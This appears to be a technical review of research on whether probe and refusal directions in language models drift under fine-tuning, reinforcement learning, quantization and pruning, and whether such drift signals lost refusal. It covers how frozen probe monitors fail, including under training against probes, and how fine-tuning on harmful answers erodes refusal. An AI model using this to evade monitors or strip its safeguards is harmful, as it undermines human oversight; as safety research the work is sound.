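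The copyrighted and private texts cannot be shared, so Laubrock repeated the main analyses with public data, asking models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. By the middle layers, this improvement was also located at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement contributed in all four models where Laubrock traced the change, and strongly in one, so post-training did change the representation of the text somewhat.

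These experiments show that token position matters when an auditor stores a reference direction. A direction computed from the text tokens may stay nearly the same even if one computed from the tokens after the text shifts, and only the second may reflect a change in how the model answers. Laubrock cites work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the markers around the user's text in a chat prompt. Tsatsos's prompts had no such markers, which may be one reason the probes transferred so well.

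Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text. The added judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. Probes fitted on news texts in the base model had ranked chat messages much as these answers did, which suggests that the model applied to chats the features that distinguish AI-written news. Probes at the text tokens changed little, so a monitor that used only those tokens would have missed the change in behaviour, whether its probe was kept from the base model or refitted after fine-tuning.

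Results from the fresh probes warrant the same caution as those of Tsatsos. A classifier using only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, above the probes' median of 1.35. The probes' success shows that activations preserve differences in wording, but it does not show that the model has a concept of authorship.

### Conflicting results on reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, the measured change in direction ranges from almost none to a rotation most of the way to perpendicular. These studies use PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO adjusts a model in small steps towards outputs that earn a higher reward, usually with a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it doesn't need the second network.

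| Source | Model and training | Quantity compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO on school mathematics | Mean-difference directions, raw cosine | 0.45 on average over layers |
| Tsatsos | Four SimpleRL checkpoints from the base models above | Mean-difference directions, cosine | At least 0.999 |
| *Capsule Lens* | Qwen2-VL, PPO on questions about images | Average direction of examples with the concept, 1 − cosine | 0.018 to 0.033 at the last layer measured |
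| *Capsule Lens* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on school mathematics | Average direction of examples with the concept, 1 − cosine | Below 0.000007 on average at every layer measured |

The values from *Capsule Lens* aren't directly comparable with the others. The method scales each activation to length one and averages the examples that have the concept, without subtracting examples that lack it. The part that all prompts share therefore stays in the average and can hide a rotation of the concept. Suppose the shared part of the activations has length 10 and the part specific to the concept has length 1. If the concept's part turns by 90°, the average points along (10, 0, 1) instead of (10, 1, 0). The cosine between these vectors is 100/101 ≈ 0.99, although the cosine between the concept's part before and after the turn is 0.

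The shared part can also create drift where a mean difference would show none, because subtracting the class means cancels any movement common to both classes. This makes the PPO result hard to interpret, although the drift was larger than the sampling error. In the language-model part of Qwen2-VL, axes computed from separate sets of examples in an unchanged model differed by 0.0176 with 25 examples and 0.0044 with 100, which implies about 0.009 with the 50 normally used. The drift under PPO was two to four times that, occurred almost entirely in the last layer measured, and continued through 200 training steps.

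The GRPO result is easier to interpret because the drift is so small. Even in the example with a shared part of length 10, a drift of 0.000007 would mean the concept rotated by only about 2°. The training ran for 750 steps on 500 problems and raised accuracy on held-out problems from 51.2% to 53.6%. For one concept, the word group for minutes, the largest distance of any example from the concept's average direction fell from 0.711 to 0.594 at the last layer. This is weak evidence that the concept as a whole became more concentrated, because the measure depends on a single outlying example.

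For comparison, *Capsule Lens* also measured drift in CLIP, a model that links images and text, as it trained from scratch. Between the tenth epoch and the end of training, the average directions of concepts in one late block drifted by roughly 0.65 to 0.87.

The sharpest conflict is between Nabi and Tsatsos, who both compared mean-difference directions. The checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had barely changed. The average cosine between the old and new activations on the same prompt was at least 0.9998, and the frozen probe's AUC moved by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos excluded these models from the main study for that reason, and warns against drawing conclusions from them about reinforcement learning in general. The records of this earlier run also don't show which of three available checkpoints it used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

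In the GRPO checkpoint that Nabi examined, the average cosine between old and new activations on the same prompt was 0.987 at the first layer, 0.489 at the last and about 0.76 over all layers. The distilled models in Tsatsos's earlier run had averages of 0.79 to 0.96. These figures come from different models and token positions, but they suggest that the GRPO checkpoint's activations had moved at least as far as those of the distilled models, which were fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. This comparison uses no concept labels, so the way the concept directions were estimated can't fully explain the conflict.

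### Possible explanations for the conflict

**The GRPO checkpoint may not have been trained from the model it was compared with.** Qwen3 models come in pretrained and post-trained versions with similar names (Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B, respectively, in Laubrock's list of models). Nabi describes the GRPO checkpoint as trained from "the Qwen3-0.6B base model", but identifies the weights used for the reference activations only as a custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation. If those activations came from the pretrained version and GRPO started from the post-trained one, the cosine of 0.45 would reflect all of Qwen's own post-training as well as the GRPO training, which would explain why the activations moved so far. Comparing the checkpoint's weights with both releases would show which one it was trained from.

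The custom implementation could also have caused differences, for instance if it recorded activations at a slightly different point in each layer. The high cosine similarity at the first layer makes a large mismatch unlikely.

Sampling error can't account for a cosine as low as 0.45. With 200 examples per class in 1,024 dimensions, and classes that vary equally in every direction, two independent estimates would have a cosine of 0.45 if the class means were 2.9 standard deviations apart. Each estimate would then have a cosine of only 0.67 with the true direction and an AUC of about 0.92 on new examples. The mean-difference direction in Nabi's base model had a higher held-out AUC, about 0.99 in the earliest layers and 1.00 from layer 18 onwards. Both models also processed the same prompts, which usually raises the agreement between estimates.

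Nabi did not scale the activations before taking cosines, which may have lowered the agreement in Qwen3-0.6B. In Tsatsos's four families, raw cosines were higher on average than scaled ones but much lower in some folds, so using raw activations can either hide a rotation or exaggerate it. A few large coordinates could have lowered the agreement in Qwen3-0.6B if their class averages changed. Averaging over 28 layers wouldn't necessarily remove this effect, because the residual stream carries large coordinates from one layer to the next.

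**Length and strength of training.** The SimpleRL models and the GRPO model in *Capsule Lens* hardly moved. Tsatsos cites Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, but a high learning rate or a weak penalty for diverging from the original model could produce much larger changes. Nabi did not train the checkpoint and doesn't know its learning rate, number of steps, reward or penalty. A single checkpoint also can't show when the direction turned during training.

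The GRPO checkpoint's name ends in "GSM8K-Think", which suggests it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Nabi read activations at the final token of the formatted prompt, from which the model begins its reply. If training changed how the model begins every reply, activations at that token would change for every prompt, most of all in the last layers, where Nabi found the greatest movement. This explanation is incomplete because agreement between the concept directions was lowest near layer 15 and partly recovered in later layers. A change shared by all prompts would also cancel in a mean difference.

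The parent model is the first explanation to check, because a mistake there would make the other differences less important. Nabi's result is still an example of rotation without loss between related models, but it doesn't yet show that reinforcement learning caused the rotation. Nabi notes the lack of control directions. Without them, a rotation specific to reasoning and factual recall can't be distinguished from a rotation of the whole space.

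Nabi did not test a frozen probe either, but one could still have worked at an agreement of 0.45. If the classes in the later model are round and six standard deviations apart, the cos θ rule gives the frozen probe a separation of 2.7 and an AUC of 0.97. At the layer with the lowest agreement, 0.17, the same rule gives an AUC of only 0.76. Whether a frozen probe still works could therefore depend on its layer.

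### Training against a probe

In all of these cases, the direction moved as a side effect of training for something else. Using a probe's score as a training target can have a much larger effect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the directions of probes updated during training rotated by up to about 90°. When the probe was frozen, its fixed threshold failed. In both cases, newly trained probes could still detect the concept.

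## Whether movement of the refusal direction predicts loss of refusal

Refusal is the best concept for testing whether a moving direction signals a change in behaviour, because researchers have often measured both in the same models. They usually measure behaviour by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Depending on the study, they identify refusals by checking for phrases from a list or by using another language model to classify the responses.

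Ordinary fine-tuning often rotates the refusal direction and weakens refusal at the same time. But training that makes a model refuse more can rotate the direction just as far, and a model can fail to refuse even when the direction hardly moves.

### Drift during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B during ten passes over harmless training data, which combined 6,659 reasoning problems with 10,000 general dialogues. At several points in training, they recomputed the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. It drifted strongly in the deeper layers of every model, although in Qwen2 it drifted even more in the middle layers. The paper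 plots these similarities but doesn't list the values.

Refusal weakened over the same training. Averaged over six sets of harmful requests (540 requests in total), the attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) similarly found that drift and attack success increased together as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. The paper represents refusal by k perpendicular directions instead of one, and measures drift as one minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. For k = 1, this is one minus the absolute value of the ordinary cosine.

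These parallel trends are weak evidence that drift causes the loss of refusal. Two quantities that both rise steadily during training will be correlated whether or not one affects the other. Neither paper reports a correlation between drift and attack success across separately trained models.

### Constraining the drift

To test for a causal link, Du, Fan and colleagues tried to keep the refusal direction from moving. Let r be the original refusal direction at a given layer, scaled to length one. For each token of the answers in the training data, their method compares the projection r·x of the current activation x with its value before training. It sums the absolute differences over all layers and tokens and adds this sum, multiplied by a weight α, to the training loss. In the table, "light constraint" means α of 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training. "Early constraint" means α of 1 or 2 during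 a warm-up stage, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The last column adds 1,000 safety examples to the training data.

| Model | Before training | No constraint | Light constraint | Early constraint | Early constraint and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

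The constraint lowered attack success in every model and raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the original direction. Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one percentage point of unconstrained training. The version with safety examples had the least drift and the lowest attack success. Part of this improvement came from the examples, which reduced attack success in Llama 2 from 61.2% to 35.3% without the constraint.

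The experiment shows that the penalty protects refusal, but it doesn't show that the penalty works by keeping the angle small. The penalty acts on the projection, and the angle can change while every projection stays the same. In the earlier example, the difference between the class means grew from (3, 0) to (3, 3), which turned the direction by 45° but left the difference in projection at 3. The penalty therefore comes closer to preserving the scores of a frozen probe than to preserving the cosine.

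The penalty also acts on the answers in the training data, not on the harmful and harmless prompts that define the direction. It restricts how the model processes ordinary text at every layer, and may prevent other changes that would have weakened refusal. A strong constraint throughout training improved safety further, but the model learned less about the task. A useful control, which the paper does not report, would be an equally strong penalty on the projection along an unrelated direction. If that protected refusal equally well, the refusal direction would not be the reason for the protection.

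Some methods protect refusal without using the refusal direction. SWAT, an earlier method, shifts more of the training onto parts of the network where changes do little harm to safety. It held attack success in Llama 3 to 31.4%, lower than either the light or the early constraint achieved without safety examples. RefusalGuard does use the refusal directions. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, trains small edits to the activations, and penalises the part of each edit that lies within the space of those directions. It kept attack success close to that of the original models, but its penalty also limits the size of a change within that space rather than an angle.

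In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) constrain the model's output instead. Their defence, SafeHold, uses eight trusted prompts to keep the probabilities of the answer's first token close to the original model's, and trains the model to produce complete refusals. It reduced attack success by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. If the refusal direction also turns less under such a defence, the smaller turn may result from preserving refusal rather than cause it.

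### Public fine-tunes

Experiments on a single training recipe can't show how well the cosine works across the varied models an auditor might receive. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examines 20 publicly available models, 12 of them from two small families. It compares each with its family's official instruction-tuned model by taking the cosine between their refusal directions at one middle layer. It also scores the models on 15 benchmarks in four groups: refusing harmful requests (Safety), refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests that sound harmful, and general ability.

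The table lists the 12 small models. A positive loss means that the model scored worse than the official one, in percentage points.

| Model and purpose | Cosine | Safety loss | Average loss on all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Aegis, safety conversations | 0.18 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| Pretrained Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Code generation | 0.41 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
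| CyberXP, threat assessment | 0.86 | 2.0 | −3.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, function calling | 0.88 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| APIGen, function calling | 0.98 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Vikhr, instruction following | 0.98 | −6.2 | −3.0 |
| Version edited to remove refusals | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, tool use | 0.71 | −18.5 | 0.9 |
| DynaGuard, guardrail | 0.92 | −0.5 | 10.1 |
| Sushi-Coder, programming | 0.97 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
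| Trained on harmful answers | 0.98 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

Han and Takahashi report only weak correlations between the cosine and the average loss. The rank correlation was about −0.23 across the 12 small models and −0.45 across the eight Llama models. Across all 20, its magnitude was no larger than about 0.3. They conclude that the cosine should not be used to decide whether a model is fit to deploy.

These correlations don't directly measure whether drift predicts loss of refusal, because the average loss also includes general ability and refusals of harmless requests. DynaGuard, for example, refused harmful requests slightly better than the official model, but lost 23 points for refusing harmless requests and 14 for general ability. Its average loss of 10.1 points looks like a failure of the cosine, but it doesn't reflect a loss of refusal.

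With the Safety loss alone, the rank correlation over the eight Llama models is −0.83, much stronger than the reported −0.45. It is −0.77 without the pretrained Llama, which is the official model's ancestor, not a fine-tune of it. In this family, the models whose direction had turned furthest tended to comply with more harmful requests. But the correlation is +0.80 among the four Qwen models and −0.49 over all 12 models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but Qwen3-1.7B-FC illustrates why the sign can reverse. Its direction turned by about 45°, yet it refused more harmful requests than the official model. It also refused many more harmless requests, losing 30 points on the score for those.

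Sushi-Coder is a clearer counterexample. It had one of the three largest Safety losses in the table, 13.5 points, even though its cosine of 0.97 would pass most thresholds.

The same training data can also rotate the refusal direction by very different amounts. One developer trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of harmful answers. The cosine stayed at 0.98 in Qwen and fell to 0.21 in Llama, while the average loss of refusal was 6.1 points in Qwen and 17.5 in Llama. The weights that Han and Takahashi measured had changed by 0.2% in Qwen and 5.5% in Llama, so the Llama model had probably changed much more overall.

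One cosine of 1.00 among the larger models is uninformative. A developer had trained only layers 48 to 63 of Qwen3.5-27B to make it comply with harmful requests, but Han and Takahashi measured the direction at layer 28. Changes in later layers can't affect activations at an earlier one when the original and modified models process the same prompt, so the cosine had to be 1. For several other models, using a different layer or averaging over more tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5.

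The behavioural scores are noisy too. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. Random errors in the scores weaken correlations, and with only 20 models, an observed correlation of −0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.16. The study shows that the cosine fails to predict loss of refusal in individual cases, but movement of the refusal direction and loss of refusal could still be related.

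### Cosine, length and the effect of ablation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared training methods that affect refusal differently. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in turn: Python code, summaries of German-language news, and science questions. They trained one version of each model on these tasks alone. They trained the other versions on 500 safety prompts as well at each stage, 350 harmful and 150 harmless. One version was trained to give supplied answers to the safety prompts, which were refusals for the harmful ones. Another was trained to match the original model's outputs on the same prompts, and a third was trained to do both.

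At each stage, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the length of the new mean difference and its cosine with the original refusal direction, using 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts at one layer per model. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction, removing the component along it from all the model's activations, and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 other harmful prompts. The table gives the results after the third task, averaged over three task orders. Attack success was measured on 240 separate requests.

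| Model and training | Cosine | Length | Attack success | Share of refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 0.42 |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | −0.29 |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Matched outputs | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 0.30 |
| Llama, original | 1 | 2.77 | 5.8% | 0.69 |
| Tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 38.3% | 0.65 |
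| Supplied answers | 0.827 | 2.51 | 1.2% | 0.06 |
| Matched outputs | 0.995 | 2.79 | 4.9% | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 1.4% | 0.54 |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone turned the refusal direction by about 43°, and attack success afterwards was 69.6%. Training with supplied answers turned it by about 44°, but attack success was only 1.0%. An auditor therefore can't tell from the angle whether a model has become more or less willing to comply. Ranking the four trained versions by cosine and by attack success gives a correlation of +0.4 in both models. A higher cosine went with slightly more harmful compliance, although four versions per model are too few to generalise from.

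Behaviour could also change a lot while the cosine stayed high. When Mistral learned from both the supplied answers and the original outputs, the cosine was 0.960, but attack success fell from 52.1% to 7.1%. The model also refused 60% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 13%.

The original Mistral complied with half of the harmful requests, and matching its outputs preserved both its refusal direction and most of that compliance. High agreement is therefore evidence that a model resembles the earlier one, which is reassuring only if the earlier model refused reliably.

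After training on the tasks alone, which weakened refusal, the length of the mean difference fell by 28% in Mistral and 12% in Llama. With supplied answers, the models refused nearly everything harmful, but the length still fell by 16% and 9%. The length therefore adds some information, though the two cases differ by only three percentage points in Llama. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not divide the length by the spread within the classes, so a shorter vector doesn't necessarily mean that the classes are harder to separate.

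Han and Takahashi also measured the separation between harmful and harmless activations, as a fraction of the separation in the official model. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, ranking the eight models by separation gave almost the same order as ranking them by cosine, so the second measure added little. Their notation suggests that they measured separation along the official model's direction. If so, a rotation of the refusal direction would reduce the measured separation even if the two sets of activations stayed equally far apart.

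Ablation tests whether the newly computed direction still controls refusal. In Llama, removing it eliminated 71% of refusals after training on matched outputs, but only 6% after training on supplied answers. Repeating the training with three random seeds for one task order gave 69% and 6%. A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B gave a similar contrast (59% and 15%). The Llama direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts after training on supplied answers, so a probe would not have detected that the direction's role had changed.

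Ablation results can also be ambiguous. Refusal in the retrained Llama may depend on a different direction or layer, or the model may refuse so strongly that removing one direction's contribution does not make it comply. The measure is also unreliable when a model rarely refuses. After training on the tasks alone, Mistral refused about nine of the 60 test prompts, so the value of −0.29 means that ablation added only two or three refusals. This value varied widely between random seeds.

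### The original direction can keep working

The original refusal direction can still affect a model after the mean difference has rotated. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a version of Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on medical text. They changed one layer's weights to strengthen its outputs along a chosen direction. Using the original chat model's refusal direction reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's own direction at the same layer reduced it only to 25%.

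The original direction also did better on prompts without the usual chat format, where varied sampling settings had made the model easier to attack. It lowered attack success from 18.4% to 10.8%, while the new direction lowered it to 16.4%. With the chat format, both directions slightly raised attack success, from 1.4% to 2.8% for the original and 2.0% for the new one. These results come from one fine-tuned model. Du, Li and colleagues had found that refusal directions from pretrained models had limited effect after post-training, but here both models had already been trained to refuse.

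Han and Takahashi similarly used the official models' directions to change the weights of every layer. This change raised the average of the four scores by 6.5 points in Aegis, where the cosine was 0.18, and by 0.1 points in Sushi-Coder, where it was 0.97. Across the 12 small models, the correlation between the cosine and the improvement was about −0.40. A low cosine is therefore no reason to discard the reference direction. The new mean difference may have changed direction because other differences between harmful and harmless prompts grew, and later layers may still respond to the old direction.

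### Behaviour that changes before the representation

Refusal can also disappear while a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Attack success on cybersecurity requests reached 97% to 98%, but newly trained probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers. The information was therefore still readable, but because the probes were newly trained, its direction may have changed.

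Refusal may even fail after the point where an auditor reads the direction. Tian and colleagues calculated how likely one of their fine-tuned models was to begin its answer to each of 110 harmful requests as a refusal. The probability was above 0.9 for 32 requests, but for 22 of those the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A direction read at the end of the prompt may reflect the tendency to start refusing, but it can't reflect what happens later in the answer.

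In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the delay between behaviour and representation in a fully controlled setting. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these expansions. The training did not directly penalise the other half.

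The deleted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. To see whether the models still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one with the same meaning, and compared the activations. If the model treats the two as equivalent, the similarity is close to 1. It stayed there after the models had nearly stopped producing deleted expansions, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Until then, the models could use deleted expansions in the input to predict what came next.

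The time until the behaviour disappears is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), because the training signal pushes consistently in one direction. The time until the representation changes is proportional to 1/η², because that change comes from random errors that accumulate slowly. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruples the time until the representation changes. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss of the representation. Luo and colleagues observed a similar separation between the two changes in a model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

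This result doesn't transfer directly to refusal directions. The similarity measure compares two inputs in the same model, so it could stay high even if the whole space rotated and the refusal direction's cosine with the earlier model's direction fell. Du, Fan and colleagues found that the refusal direction moved most at the start of fine-tuning, which doesn't look like a slow drift. The two findings are compatible if the direction turns early while the distinction between harmful and harmless requests remains readable, as it did in the models of Tian and colleagues. In that case, even a perfectly accurate new probe would not be evidence that the model still refuses.

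## Quantization

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy uses about a quarter of the memory, so it can run on a laptop or a phone. To make one, software divides the weights into small groups, spaces 16 allowed values over each group's range, and replaces every weight with the nearest allowed value. An 8-bit copy has 256 allowed values per group, so the gaps between them, and the rounding errors, are 17 times smaller. Software can also round numbers while the model runs. Activation quantization rounds the inputs to the matrix multiplications. Key-value cache quantization rounds the key and value vectors that each attention block stores for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them.

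Rounding should disturb a concept's direction differently from training. Training pushes the weights towards a target and can adapt later layers to changes in earlier ones, but simple rounding does neither. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and rounding changes W to W + E. If the class means of the input differ by d, the class means of the output differ by Wd before rounding and by Wd + Ed afterwards. If E behaves like random noise, Ed has no particular relation to the concept and is about as large relative to Wd as E is relative to W. A relative error of 10% would therefore turn the direction by about 6° in one layer, and further errors would accumulate in later layers. The total turn should be moderate and depend mainly on the number of bits.

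### Directions after weight quantization

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, compared mean-difference directions in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had a 16-bit original, an 8-bit copy (INT8) and a 4-bit copy in NF4, a format suited to normally distributed weights. They computed a sentiment direction, which separated positive from negative text, in three models and a length direction, which separated wordy from terse reasoning, in all four. They repeated the calculation on five samples of contrasting pairs, using the same pairs for all three versions of a model.

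The cosine between the INT8 and 16-bit directions was 0.989 to 0.998, or an angle of 4° to 9°. For NF4 it was 0.945 to 0.990, or 8° to 19°. Llama-3.1-8B was the most sensitive to NF4, with cosines of 0.945 to 0.962, and Gemma-2-9B was the least, with 0.988 to 0.990. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B fell in between.

In all 21 comparisons, the INT8 and NF4 directions resembled each other less than either resembled the original. Unrelated rounding errors would produce this pattern. If two directions depart from the original at right angles to each other, the cosine between them is the product of their cosines with the original, so cosines of 0.99 and 0.95 give 0.94. If NF4 had moved the direction further along the same path as INT8, the two quantized directions would have been closer to each other than the NF4 direction was to the original.

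Varshney made a similar comparison for the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using simulated weight rounding and 89 prompts per class. The cosine was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits, or about 1° and 15°. The relative weight errors were 0.6% and 10.7%. The angle therefore grew roughly in proportion to the error, as the random-noise calculation predicts, although two bit widths are a weak test of this.

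To test whether sampling error could explain the 4-bit result, Varshney measured the split-half agreement inside the 4-bit model. It averaged 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between splits. The cosine of 0.965 was more than two standard deviations lower, which meets Varshney's criterion for a rotation. The evidence is stronger than this criterion implies, because each half contained only half the prompts. The Spearman–Brown correction raises the comparison value to 0.990 for directions computed from all 89 prompts.

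At 8 bits, Varshney reports "no detected movement" and declines to call the direction preserved without a formal equivalence test. The rule couldn't have detected a fall in the cosine smaller than about 0.01. But the estimates were reliable enough to support a stronger conclusion, because by the earlier formula for shared prompts, even perfectly correlated errors could hide a turn of no more than about 1°.

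### The published cosine of 0.996

Varshney's main target is a result from *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), which compared refusal directions before and after compression in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The cosines were 0.996 and 0.990 after 8-bit rounding with LLM.int8(), and 0.996 and 0.994 after AWQ, which uses activation statistics to protect influential weights. AWQ is usually a 4-bit method, but the paper gives a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean 8 bits.

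Varshney asked whether the published cosine of 0.996 exceeded the split-half agreement expected from sampling alone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that agreement was about 0.98 at layers 4, 8 and 12 and just above 0.99 at layers 16, 20 and 24. The published cosine is higher than all six values, but those values come from a narrower model and 256 prompts per class. Varshney therefore took the largest class distance ρ from the six layers and calculated the agreement for Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, either leaving ρ unchanged or scaling it with the model's width. The table adds a row for 128 prompts, calculated with the same formula.

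| Prompts per class | Split-half agreement, ρ unchanged | Split-half agreement, ρ scaled with width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9583 | 0.9839 |
| 128 | 0.9671 | 0.9874 |
| 256 | 0.9833 | 0.9937 |
| 512 | 0.9916 | 0.9968 |
| 1,024 | 0.9958 | 0.9984 |

With ρ unchanged, 0.996 exceeds the agreement at every sample size, but only by 0.0002 at 1,024 prompts. With ρ scaled, it is below the agreement from 512 prompts upwards. Varshney concludes that the published cosine can't be interpreted as preservation without knowing the sample size, and states that Chhabra and Khalili did not report it. However, Chhabra and Khalili's description of the experiment gives 128 training prompts per class for computing the directions. At that size, all four of their cosines exceed both values in the table. After correction to the full sample size, the comparison values rise to 0.983 and 0.994. The two cosines of 0.996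 still exceed both, but the 0.990 for Llama 3 exceeds only the lower one.

A cosine would still be informative if it fell short. With shared prompts, an unchanged model gives a cosine of 1 at any sample size. The agreement in the table rises with the number of prompts because larger samples can reveal smaller turns. A cosine of 0.996 from 1,024 prompts would be good evidence that the direction had turned by about 5° and not much further. By the cos θ rule, a 5° turn reduces a frozen probe's separation by only 0.4%. Varshney's warning matters more for weakly separated concepts.

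### Pruned models as a contrast

Chhabra and Khalili also pruned the two Llama models, setting half of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, also uses the size of the activations that each weight multiplies, so it needs sample text. For this, they used either harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused or ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows attack success before and after pruning.

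| Model, pruning method and sample text | Cosine | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, magnitude | 0.337 | 16% → 60% | 9% → 35% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, refused requests | 0.351 | 16% → 17% | 9% → 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, Alpaca | 0.539 | 16% → 17% | 9% → 24% |
| Llama 3, Wanda, refused requests | 0.732 | 1% → 1% | 1% → 4% |
| Llama 3, Wanda, Alpaca | 0.902 | 1% → 4% | 1% → 13% |

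Chhabra and Khalili argue that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the refusal direction. The table supports this explanation only weakly. Two Llama 2 models had cosines of about 0.34, but plain attack success rose by 44 points in one and by 1 point in the other. Among the Llama 3 models, the one with the higher cosine had lost more refusals. Chhabra and Khalili also did not measure attack success in the quantized models, relying instead on earlier work for the claim that they were safer.

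A simpler possible cause of the low cosines is that the compared directions came from different layers or token positions. Chhabra and Khalili chose the most effective layer and token position separately in each model. The choice stayed the same in every quantized model but changed in four of the five pruned ones. The exception was Llama 3 pruned with Alpaca, which had the highest cosine of the five, 0.902. The other four cosines therefore reflect both the effect of pruning and the difference between two layers or token positions, which can be large even in an unchanged model.

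### Steering and ability after rounding

To compare steering between precisions, Bhandari and Wade adjusted its strength until each version showed a similar relative change in sentiment, then measured how much steering reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems. The reduction was 1.0 percentage point smaller for the INT8 copies than for the originals, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger, which lies within the 3-point margin they had chosen for equivalence. For NF4 the reduction was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval ran from 6.7 smaller to 3.3 larger, which is too wide to show whether the effects are equivalent. The quantized copies needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the steering strength of the originals. Steering the length of reasoning broke down at similar strengths in all three versions.

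The size of the turn in a model's direction did not indicate which model rounding had damaged most. Without steering, Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% with NF4, while Llama's fell only from 86.3% to 84.2%, even though Llama's direction had turned more. Gemma had the highest NF4 cosines but still lost 5 points. (The paper puts the variation in every model except Mistral at under 4 points, which is inconsistent with its own figures for Gemma.)

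Bhandari and Wade steered each copy with a vector computed from that same copy, which shows that a new direction works after quantization but doesn't test a stored one. Varshney applied directions from the 16-bit model to quantized copies, in 45,000 responses, but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the phrase-matching classifier against human judgment. Varshney describes two results as too large for classifier errors to explain. First, ablating the stored direction suppressed a large share of refusals at every bit width tested. Second, adding the direction in proportion to the length of the activations made the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts at the lowest strength, but at four times that strength the measured refusal rate was zero at every bit width. Varshney did not check the quality of the responses, so the zero may mean only that the text had become incoherent.

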